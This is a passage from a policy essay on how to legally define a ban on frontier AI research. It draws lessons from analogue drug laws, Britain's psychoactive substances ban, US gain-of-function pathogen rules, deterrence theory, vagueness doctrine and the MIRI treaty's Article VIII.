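3. If somebody intends it for human consumption, the law treats it as a drug in the strictest schedule.

This catch-all clause is tied to a list, so it covers close relatives of known drugs but not a drug with a completely new structure, however dangerous.

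The requirement of human consumption led sellers to relabel stimulants as "bath salts" or "plant food" and print "not for human consumption" on the packet. Prosecutors could counter with other evidence of intent, such as a price far above that of real plant food. In 2018 Congress specified that a lack of marketing or labeling for human consumption isn't enough by itself to show that the seller didn't intend people to consume the product.

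The similarity test has caused more lasting trouble because chemists have no standard measure of when two structures are substantially similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a Colorado case about a drug called AET, the government's own chemists disagreed, and the judge ruled for the defendants on constitutional grounds.

*McFadden v. United States* (2015) settled what a seller must know to be convicted. Stephen McFadden had sold bath salts through a video store in Virginia, and on recorded phone calls he compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was. Alternatively, they can show that he knew its identity and the features that make it an analogue, even if he thought it was legal. The trial judge had told the jury only that McFadden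 must have intended people to consume the substance, so the Court sent the case back.

Applied to AI research, the *McFadden* rule would treat projects A and C much as the specimen knowledge clause does. A sincere belief that the method was legal would also be no defense for the team in project A, which presents cheaper training as energy saving.

The similarity test would work badly for AI research. It would probably miss Project B, a general problem solver without neural networks, because a list is unlikely to name any method that resembles it. Catching new designs like this is one of the main reasons to want a catch-all clause. Similarity is also even less clear in machine learning than in chemistry. Changing one line of an optimizer's code can make it perform very differently, and optimizers that share almost no code can produce nearly the same model.

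### The British ban by effect

Britain tried to ban new drugs by their effects rather than by their similarity to drugs already banned. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers added drugs to a list one by one or in chemical families, but new ones kept appearing. The European Union's drug monitoring agency recorded 101 new substances in 2014 and 98 in 2015. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead covers any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system.

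That definition alone would cover coffee, so the Act exempts alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already on the 1971 list, as well as approved scientific research. It bans making, importing and supplying other psychoactive substances but generally leaves possession for personal use legal outside prisons. A supplier commits an offence only if they know or suspect, or ought to know or suspect, that the substance is psychoactive, and are at least reckless about whether somebody will take it for that effect.

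The Home Office reviewed the Act in November 2018 and found that it had largely ended open sales. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. The share of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 0.7% in 2015–16 to 0.4% in 2017–18, and among people aged 16 to 24 it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The figures on use are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may explain part of the fall. Deaths involving these drugs halved to 61 in 2017 and then rose to 125 in 2018.

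Even with an effects test, people disagreed about which substances the Act covered. The government at first expected it to ban poppers, which widen the blood vessels and cause a brief rush. In March 2016 its drug advisers argued that poppers fell outside the definition because they affect the brain only indirectly, and ministers accepted this. Two years later, in *R v Rochester*, the Court of Appeal read the definition to include indirect effects, which put the legality of poppers in doubt again.

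Two prosecutions in Britain collapsed in August 2017 after the defense argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was exempt as a medicine because hospitals and dentists use it for pain. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument a few months later in *R v Chapman*, holding that canisters sold for recreation are not medicinal products. The general clause already covered supply, but the government also wanted to punish possession, and that required a list entry. In November 2023 it added nitrous oxide to the 1971 list, against its advisers' recommendation. Chefs and hospitals can still use the gas.

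Shops can no longer make their trade legal by switching to a new molecule, so the Act stopped the kind of relabeling it was aimed at. It succeeded partly because shops sell openly to the public and partly because a psychoactive substance affects anyone who takes it. Psychoactivity is still hard to prove, though. The government's advisers warned in 2015 that nobody could prove it beyond doubt without human experience of the substance, so laboratories usually test whether the substance acts on the relevant receptors in cells. The nearest AI equivalent, a trial on a small model, is much less reliable than these tests.

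The exemptions would also be harder to write for AI. Parliament could exempt coffee by name because people know what coffee is and roughly what it does. An effect clause on AI research would need to exempt data cleaning, faster networking and routine bug fixes, which can all make training cheaper, but any of these could hide a significant advance.

### US rules on dangerous pathogen research

In 2011 two teams made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the public debate about "gain-of-function" research to these projects. The term refers broadly to any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, so most of the work it covers is harmless. US officials have been trying since 2011 to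 define which of this work is dangerous.

| Year | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dual-use research policy | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 named agents and toxins |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible |
| 2017 | Review framework | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen |
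| 2024 | Combined policy | A longer list of agents, plus work that may produce a pathogen with pandemic potential |
| 2025 | Executive order | Seven outcomes, for any infectious agent or toxin |
| 2026 | Replacement policy | Nearly the same seven outcomes, including a "substantial risk" of one |

The measures mostly apply to federally funded research. The 2014 pause and the measures of 2025 and 2026 stop funding, while the others require extra review.

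The 2012 policy covered an experiment only if it involved one of 15 listed agents, such as anthrax or Ebola, and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The list of effects was general enough to last, but the list of agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The White House's pause of October 2014, which followed accidents at federal laboratories, covered SARS and MERS.

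### Predicting what an experiment will do

The pause covered experiments reasonably expected to make one of the three types of virus more dangerous in mammals, so applying it required predicting their results. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects. NIH had since allowed ten to resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS projects show how such wording can cover useful work. Ordinary mice don't get MERS, so some researchers who wanted to test vaccines were adapting the virus to make mice ill. This fell under the pause because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal, even though the purpose was to protect people.

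The pause may also have missed work it was meant to stop. NIH was paying the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance for research with the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH decided that these experiments fell outside the pause because it didn't expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. It told EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, claims that the reviewers relied on assumptions and skipped deeper checks. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) describes the work as gain-of-function research that NIH kept funding. NIH said in 2021 that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report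 this immediately. EcoHealth disputed the second claim.

None of this shows that the experiments caused COVID-19. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature on such research and found no source that had definitively traced an outbreak to it. However, one of the eight experts GAO interviewed believed that COVID-19 came from such research "beyond a reasonable doubt". The case matters for the design of a ban because a funder and its critics could read the same proposal and disagree about whether the rule covered it. They disagreed about the likely result, so a more honest description of the project might not have settled the dispute.

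The 2017 framework relied on prediction too. The funding agency decided whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen and, if so, sent it to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for review. According to Reason, the department's panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved nearly all of them unchanged. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concluded that the framework's wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO asked HHS to define the standard, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

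The 2024 policy would have widened the set of experiments that need special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. The policy had little chance to work, because President Trump issued an executive order on May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect.

### What happened when the list of agents disappeared

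The 2025 order covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. Research can therefore meet the outcome condition through its purpose or its effects. The outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, so the main change was to apply them to all agents.

Within two days, NIH had stopped accepting applications for such research (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). In June it gave grant holders until the end of the month to check their own projects and ruled out exceptions for work that met the definition (NIH, 2025). By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, and its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had sent a letter flagging another 172 for possible suspension.

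Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better tuberculosis treatment, counted at least 22 suspended awards for research on the disease. NIH had flagged 12 of them under the outcome that covers making an agent resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended studies used standard techniques to find out which genes let the bacterium survive antibiotics or the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Microbiologists may have to grow resistant bacteria to learn how resistance works, so a clause meant to prevent new superbugs can also cover much of the research on how to treat existing ones. Treatment Action Group has a clear interest in the grants, but a letter led by the microbiology society ASM (2025) also objected to the suspensions on behalf of 40 organizations.

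The suspensions resulted partly from how officials applied the order. Staff at the NIH institute for infectious diseases had first listed every project that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged fell outside it. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called that judgment inappropriate and said that Memoli had ordered staff to submit the full list. Many of the projects might have been able to continue under the order's wording, "seek or achieve", but NIH paused any project that could potentially qualify.

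The projects also stayed suspended for much longer than the order's timetable implied. The order gave the White House 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than a year. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then said that all work the agency had identified as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it set its own requirements. If that is literally true, NIH had released none of the work after a year, compared with ten of 21 projects during the three-year pause that began in 2014. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier pause covered only three types of virus.

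### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It divides research into two tiers. Federal money can't pay for work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Work that could "potentially" have one of the outcomes, with the same possible consequences, can receive federal money only after a new independent body has reviewed it.

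Whether a project is illegal to fund or only needs review therefore depends on how likely the outcome is. Under the policy, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy doesn't define a substantial risk. A footnote calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the risks, but it doesn't specify whether a large benefit can make a project in the prohibited tier eligible for funding. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

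Supporters think this looseness is necessary. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the review of borderline work in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do. He adds that most of the seven outcomes were already in a 2004 report by the US National Academies, so at least the list of effects has remained relevant. ASM (2026) objects that the broad categories could impede research the country needs for future outbreaks. Both could be right, since wording broad enough to cover unforeseen experiments may also cover routine ones.

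The policy is not yet fully operational, and the paused projects are on hold until it is. The review body is due by October 18, 2026, and guidance for institutions by November 17, although another passage gives agencies 180 days, which would run into January. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the expected implementation date.

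A related rule for companies that make DNA to order has the same difficulty. These companies have screened requests by comparing them with listed pathogens. The lawyer Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from October 13 they must also look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. At the start of October the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this. An effects test can take longer to put into practice than a list because somebody has to work out how to measure the effect.

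### What an AI ban could take from the pathogen rules

With the list of agents gone, a virologist can no longer escape the rules by choosing an unlisted virus. But she can still describe the expected result as harmless, because the new policy leaves the first judgment to researchers, who must state in writing whether their own proposals qualify. The review body may audit up to 25% of the proposals that researchers declare safe, and a false declaration can cost up to five years of federal life-science funding. An AI regulator could also use random audits, since it would never have enough experts to read everything.

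Under the pathogen policy's rule on unexpected results, a scientist whose experiment turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. This rule works much like the European duty to notify and would suit project C, the hospital's optimizer. But the policy also allows penalties for failing to recognize such a result, which would be harsh on radiologists who have no reason to test their optimizer on a language model.

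The evidence from 2014 and 2025 favors limiting an effect clause to a named subject. The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects and named three types of virus. Under the 2025 order, which didn't name any, officials suspended twice as many projects and flagged another 172. In AI, "makes models more capable" is probably closer to "confers resistance" than to "creates a pandemic virus", because routine research has that effect all the time. A drafter could, for example, limit the clause to methods tested on general-purpose language models, but it would then not cover project B.

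Some of the pathogen rules have no good equivalent in AI research. They work through grants, so the usual penalty is the loss of public money, and the policy only encourages privately funded laboratories to comply. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, and a government would need criminal penalties or licenses to bind them, which would make vague wording much riskier for the people it covers.

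The 2026 policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country on a list of concern. A biologist may design a dangerous virus on a computer, but the prohibition applies once she proposes to make it. Regulators therefore have a physical step to control between the design and any harm. In AI research the design is already software, so a small group can try it the same day. The closest equivalent to making the virus is a large training run, and Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check those runs for unapproved methods.

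## Who carries the uncertainty

Every ban leaves some projects in doubt, and that doubt does harm even when everybody obeys the law. The tuberculosis researchers whose grants NIH suspended in 2025 had to stop work while officials decided how to apply a definition. To compare the designs fairly, it helps to separate the effort of finding out whether a project is lawful, the delay in getting an answer, and the harm done by a wrong answer.

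Finding out whether a prohibition covers a project takes lawyers, experts and sometimes experiments, since people may not know whether a training method works on large models until someone tries it. Researchers and regulators pay for most of this. A researcher waiting for an answer loses time and perhaps her staff, who may take other jobs, and the wait can also delay a treatment. Officials may also get the answer wrong and stop harmless work or let dangerous work continue.

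The public bears the risk when a dangerous project goes ahead because it isn't on the list of prohibited research. Under a treaty, people in other countries bear that risk too, although they had no say in the decision. For example, Brazilians would bear the consequences of a British regulator's mistake. The public also loses when a ban stops useful research, such as work that would have led to a new treatment, but few people notice that loss.

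| Design | Finding out | Waiting | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative list | Mostly the regulator, who has to write and update the list | Researchers wait little, but the public is exposed until the next revision | Mostly the public, when a dangerous project is unlisted |
| Allowlist | Mostly the researcher, who has to show that a project fits an entry or deserves a new one | Researchers with unlisted projects, and anyone who would benefit from them | Researchers, if harmless work is unlisted; the public, if a permitted field produces a dangerous method |
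| Catch-all with a knowledge standard | The researcher, then a court | Researchers who ask for a ruling first | The researcher, if a court infers knowledge she didn't have; the public, if she honestly didn't know |
| Catch-all without one | The researcher, then a court | Researchers who ask for a ruling first | Mostly the researcher, even if she couldn't have foreseen the effect |

### Paying for clarity before or after

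Lawyers distinguish between rules, which lawmakers spell out before people act, and standards, which courts spell out afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Negative lists and allowlists are mostly rules, while a catch-all clause is mostly a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the work involved in writing and applying rules and standards. A rule usually takes more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance what it covers. A standard takes more work to apply, because each person has to predict what a court would decide, and in a dispute the court has to decide it. Lawmakers write a rule once, but people may apply it thousands of times, so rules tend to suit common conduct and standards tend to suit rare conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply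 what it requires. A researcher who would have to pay a law firm for an opinion may guess instead.

Suppose that writing a list of banned research costs $20 million more than writing a catch-all clause, but each use of the clause costs $10,000 more in lawyers' and officials' time than each use of the list. (Both figures are invented.) The list is then cheaper if people use it more than 2,000 times. If the field moves so fast that officials have to rewrite the list every year at the same cost, it is cheaper only if people use it more than 2,000 times a year.

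Some legal questions come up much more often than others in AI research. Thousands of teams adapt existing models to new tasks every year, and it would be wasteful to make each one ask a court whether this is legal. Attempts to build a general problem solver without neural networks, as in project B, may happen only a few times a decade. Kaplow's argument supports a rule for the routine work and a standard for the rare project.

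The argument is weaker when the drafters don't know which methods are dangerous, because they can't find out by spending more on drafting. A standard lets them postpone the decision until the facts are clearer. That is an advantage if a late decision does little harm, but supporters of an AI ban think a late decision could be disastrous.

A vague law is also different from a simple one. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats the precision of a law separately from the choice between rules and standards. "No training above 10²⁴ FLOP" is simple and clear, while a fifty-page catch-all clause with a dozen exceptions could still leave a court to decide most of what it means.

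### How doubt deters too much or too little

Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a vague law can make people too cautious, even though it also lets offenders hope to get away with breaking it. Their working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) sets out the mathematics, using the example of a railroad whose engines might set fire to neighboring fields.

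The railroad makes more money if it runs more trains or spends less on equipment to catch sparks. A court will later decide how much risk was reasonable, and the railroad pays for all the harm if it took more. Suppose it takes exactly the amount of risk that is best for society as a whole. Let *H* be the expected harm and *p* the chance that the court finds the railroad liable anyway. A little more risk raises the harm at a rate *H*′ and the chance of liability at a rate *p*′. The railroad gains by taking more risk if

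(1 − *p*)*H*′ > *p*′*H*

and by taking less risk if the inequality is reversed. The left side is the extra harm that the railroad can expect other people to pay for, because the court may let it off. The right side is the cost of being a little more likely to pay the whole bill.

The railroad can become too cautious because its bill jumps from nothing to the entire harm when it exceeds the permitted level. If the court charged only for the harm above that level, this jump would disappear, and uncertainty could only make the railroad too bold. Calfee and Craswell also show that even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, a railroad that has to pay for all the harm will usually be too cautious. The exception is when the best level of risk is close to zero, which leaves little expected harm to pay for.

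Supporters of an AI ban might say this exception covers their case, because they want almost none of the dangerous research to happen. But a prison sentence doesn't shrink with the expected harm the way damages do. Someone who narrowly misjudges the line may go from no penalty to years in prison. Calfee and Craswell also assume in their model that people care only about average gains and losses. When they relax this assumption, people who dislike risk become even more cautious, and most researchers presumably dislike the risk of prison.

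A simpler, invented example shows how quickly doubt can stop lawful work. A project is worth *V* to a laboratory. There is a chance *q* that a court will later decide it was banned, in which case the laboratory pays a penalty worth *F*. The laboratory goes ahead only if *V* is greater than *qF*. If *F* is ten times *V*, it will drop any project with more than a 10% chance of being illegal, even though nearly nine in ten of the projects just above that line are lawful. (If the laboratory also lost the value of a banned project, it would stop at about 9%.)

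The calculation so far assumes that the authorities learn about every project. The next table allows for hidden ones.

| Who is deciding | Value of the project | Penalty | Chance that authorities find out | Stops if the chance of illegality exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company working openly | $1 million | $10 million | 100% | 10% |
| University team working openly | $100,000 | $10 million | 100% | 1% |
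| Company working in secret | $1 million | $10 million | 5% | Never stops |

The secret company goes ahead even if it is certain the work is illegal, because its expected penalty is only $500,000. To deter it, the government would have to raise the penalty above $20 million. The open company would then drop any project with more than a 5% chance of being illegal, and the university team would stop at 0.5%. The same law can therefore deter honest researchers too much and secretive ones too little, and raising the penalty reduces the second problem but worsens the first. Better detection, for example through rewards for whistleblowers, would deter the secret company without adding to the open company's risk.

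The university team is more cautious than the company because it has less to gain from each project. A vague ban with a fixed penalty would probably be hardest on academics and small firms, who also have fewer lawyers. Large companies dislike vagueness too, and Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that sophisticated corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. A company can adjust to a vaguer law by complying a little more or less, but they argue that this barely offsets the greater chance that a regulator will object.

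Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative. The ban is meant to cause a fall of that size. But if the line between frontier research and neighboring fields is vague, investors and students would have reason to avoid those fields as well. Most of the early drop in American stem-cell research came too soon for Bush's policy to explain it, which is at least consistent with this kind of caution.

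### How many decisions a regulator would face

A regulator's share of the burden depends mainly on how many projects it has to judge. Suppose researchers start 10,000 AI projects a year, each ruling takes an expert two days, and an expert works 200 days a year. All the assumptions in this table are invented.

| Design | Which projects need a ruling | Rulings a year | Full-time experts |
|---|---|---|---|
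| Negative list | The 5% that come close to an entry | 500 | 5 |
| Allowlist | 10% that may fit an entry, and 10% whose researchers apply for a new one | 2,000 | 20 |
| Catch-all with voluntary rulings | Half of the 30% whose researchers have real doubts | 1,500 | 15 |
| Catch-all with compulsory registration | All of them | 10,000 | 100 |

The negative list takes little work to run partly because the regulator never sees most projects. If 20 of the 10,000 projects are dangerous and half of those use unlisted methods, ten dangerous projects go ahead legally each year without anyone deciding to allow them. Under the catch-all clause with voluntary rulings, the teams behind another 1,500 doubtful projects don't ask for a ruling. They either give up lawful work or risk breaking the rule, and the regulator doesn't know which.

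A hundred experts is not many for a government, and accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly reject 5% of the harmless ones, which would be impressive for predictions about research. They would stop 18 dangerous projects, miss two, and stop 499 harmless ones, or about 28 harmless projects for each dangerous one stopped. Somebody who expects a single mistake to be catastrophic might accept that ratio, but the researchers behind the 499 projects would need a quick way to appeal.

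Software could do some of the reviewing, and a narrower duty to register would reduce errors. Scher would require registration only from high-risk organizations and researchers. If they ran 1,000 of the projects, ten experts could review them. However, the regulator would miss the hospital in project C, which nobody would have thought to call high-risk.

### Ways to shift the burden

Lawmakers can shift the burdens without changing which research they ban. A knowledge standard protects researchers who make an honest mistake, such as the hospital team with its optimizer, but leaves the public to bear the risk of that mistake. An "is informed" notice makes the regulator responsible for finding the project and explaining the problem, and the public bears the risk until the researchers receive the notice.

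Strict liability, which means punishing people regardless of what they knew or intended, puts the risk on the researcher. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* calls it essential for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. The post points out that product liability and export controls already penalize dangerous situations before anyone is hurt. It also calls for precise thresholds, which matter a great deal. Strict liability is fairly reasonable for a compute cap, because a developer can count the operations in a training run. A new method has no such number, so a vague clause with strict liability would punish researchers for failing to predict what experts can't predict either.

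American courts are also reluctant to combine strict liability with long sentences. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court heard the case of a man who owned an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically and who said he hadn't known it could. The statute didn't mention knowledge, but the offense carried up to ten years in prison, and the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the rifle illegal.

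The burden of proof determines who benefits when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose experts are split on whether the cheaper training method in project A would work on large models. A prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it would work would lose, and the project could continue. Under a licensing system, the team would have to show that the method wouldn't make large models cheaper to train. It would also lose, and the project would have to stop.

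A deadline can likewise determine who bears the consequences of delay. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people can generally begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Slow review therefore increases the risk to patients in the trial. If silence meant refusal, slow review would instead delay the company and future patients. An AI regulator with too few experts would probably let some projects begin without proper review under the same 30-day rule.

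Pre-registration, in which researchers submit their plans before they start, combines several of these shifts. Scher expects it mainly to prevent people from doing banned research by accident. He adds that a violation would then mean either that the authority classified the project wrongly or that the researcher avoided registering it properly, which is itself a flagrant offense. Bad actors would find it harder to claim they had misunderstood the law. Scher's precedents are the reviews of human-subjects research and clinical trials, though he thinks automation could make registration much faster than either.

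Prior approval protects honest researchers only if the law makes it binding. Otherwise a team could register its plan, get permission, and still be prosecuted because a court disagreed with the authority. Approval also covers only the registered plan, and experiments often depart from their plans, so researchers have to judge when a project has changed enough to need new approval. The authority takes the blame if it classifies a project wrongly, but the public still suffers any harm that results.

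### Limits on vague crimes

The US Constitution limits how much uncertainty a criminal law can put on the people it binds. Under the due process clauses, courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits or if it is so open-ended that police and prosecutors can enforce it arbitrarily. The Colorado judge who ruled for the defendants in a case over the drug AET relied on this doctrine.

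In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a catch-all clause as too vague. The clause was part of a federal statute that imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The statute named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply the clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. They had disagreed for years about the results. But the Court said it didn't doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a particular person actually did.

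An AI effect clause has the advantage of applying to an actual project, but a judge would still have to estimate how the project might affect future models and decide how large an effect is enough. Under the specimen clause on research "likely to make general-purpose AI more capable", a defendant could fairly ask whether a gain of 0.1% counts.

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court said vagueness is more tolerable when a law regulates business, when the penalties are civil, when the law requires intent or knowledge, and when people can ask an official what it means before they act. Courts are stricter when a law threatens free speech.

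Research prohibitions can restrict free speech because researchers publish and teach. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that requiring export licenses for encryption source code unconstitutionally restrained publication. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. A ban on publishing training methods would again raise the question of whether such restraints are constitutional.

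In a related case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist organizations, even for peaceful purposes. The law covered only organizations on an official list and people who knowingly helped them, and it left people free to speak independently. By analogy, a clause against knowingly helping a named laboratory would have a better chance in court than a clause against publishing work that any laboratory might use.

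Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits punishment for an act that wasn't a crime when the person did it. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to require that people be able to foresee what is criminal, with legal advice if necessary. Under Article 7, judges also can't extend a crime by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. But the court accepts some vagueness. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that French law reserved for pharmacies, such as vitamin C, complained that the definition of a medicinal product was too vague. The court ruled against him, partly because people who run a business can be expected to take special care over its legal risks. A European court would probably expect the same care from an AI company, but perhaps not from the students in project E.

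A catch-all backed by prison could survive in either system if it applies only to knowing violations and researchers can get a ruling in advance. The law would be easier to defend if it reserved prison for people who ignored a notice or continued after a refusal, and used fines or the loss of a license for everyone else. The drawback is that the first team to make a dangerous discovery in good faith would face little punishment, even though one discovery may be enough to cause the harm the law is meant to prevent.

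A tougher bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is now in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, some company decision-makers and individuals who recklessly violate it could get up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would protect somebody who never suspected a problem but not somebody who suspected one and carried on. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Defense lawyers would ask how many domains make a broad range and how easy the modification has to be. A new federal department could answer some of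 these questions in advance, which would help the law survive a vagueness challenge.

### Letting a committee decide

Most proposals have a committee of experts settle the definitions that lawmakers leave open. Critics complain that such a treaty doesn't really define the banned research, because whatever the committee calls dangerous is illegal. Researchers can't learn the law by reading the treaty, and governments that sign it don't know what they have agreed to ban. The committee would also be under heavy pressure from companies that want fewer restrictions, and could easily claim to have drawn a sensible line when it hadn't.

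The main reply is that nobody else can keep the definitions up to date. Congress took fourteen years to add aircraft to the law on stolen vehicles after *McBoyle*, and airplanes change much more slowly than training methods. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body modify definitions as conditions change or when researchers ask. They also want few governments to have a say over changes to the agreement, so that it can respond quickly. The drawback is that researchers in other member countries would have to obey definitions that the United States and China had approved.

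US law allows some delegation of this kind. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a couple's conviction for making a drug that the attorney general had temporarily banned under a power to act against imminent hazards to public safety. The couple argued that only Congress could create crimes, but the Court found that Congress had set enough limits on the attorney general's power. Delegating to an international committee would be more difficult. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress or a federal agency would therefore probably have to adopt the committee's definitions before an American could go to prison for violating them.

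Lawmakers could limit the committee's discretion by giving it a test to apply. One suggestion is to ban any system that still works well when other researchers move it to a different field, since this is a sign of generality. An advantage of this test is that researchers can run it. It would identify the optimizer in project C, but it would also cover most ordinary machine learning tools, which people value because they work in many fields.

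Requiring the committee to publish every decision with reasons would be a better check. Outsiders could compare similar cases, and researchers could learn what the committee allows without asking. This would work well for approvals and routine refusals. However, published reasons for decisions on the most dangerous methods could help other laboratories reconstruct those methods, as a public notice might. The committee would have to keep those reasons secret, so outsiders could not check the decisions that matter most.

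## Mixed designs in the AI drafts of 2025 and 2026

Drafters of recent AI bans have mostly combined designs, hoping to get the certainty of a list without its gaps. The treaty that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025 uses a combined design to restrict research. Two bills from September 2026, one before the British Parliament and one before the US Congress, use combined designs to restrict AI systems. Both bills affect most research only indirectly, although the British bill also prohibits one kind of research outright.

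### Article VIII of the MIRI treaty

Article VIII of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues begins with an effects test that restricts "only" research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine the checks that countries make on one another. It then gives four examples of restricted research, introduced by the word "includes". The article also exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited tiers and could revise the definitions, as in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft.

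The examples are narrower than that draft's five entries:

| Subject | Five-entry list | Article VIII, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in capability or efficiency | Improvements that "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut compute |
| Distributed training | The whole topic | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities |
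| Training on consumer hardware | The whole topic | No entry, though methods designed to evade the compute limits count |
| Paradigms beyond machine learning | The whole topic | No separate entry, but the general test applies to them |
| AI chips | Fabrication and better designs | The same |

The word "dramatically" could make a large difference. Project A cuts training compute by a third, and few engineers would call that dramatic. But if sixteen such savings compounded, they would cut the compute needed about 657-fold, slightly more than the 625-fold gain that would defeat a compute cap. A regulator that judged each project separately might allow all sixteen.

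The entries on AI chips have no minimum. A chip that uses 1% less power is "more efficient" but hardly brings superintelligence closer. The designer's lawyer would argue that the word "only" in the opening sentence subjects every entry to the general test. The regulator could reply that the drafters set minimums for training methods and presumably left them out for chips on purpose. The lawyer probably has the better argument, because "only" limits the whole article.

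The exemption for applications adds little protection, because it covers medical research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels", which the general test wouldn't restrict anyway. A second version of the exemption, which calls application research "permitted and encouraged", leaves out the words "toward ASI levels". A hospital whose work slightly improved general capability would therefore meet the first version but not the second. The word "only" would probably keep its research lawful, but a cautious hospital might not want to rely on that.

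Article VIII also has no knowledge standard, because it binds governments. Each country would write its own penalties and could decide whether to punish honest mistakes. Under Article IX, countries would set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which the hospital in project C could use.

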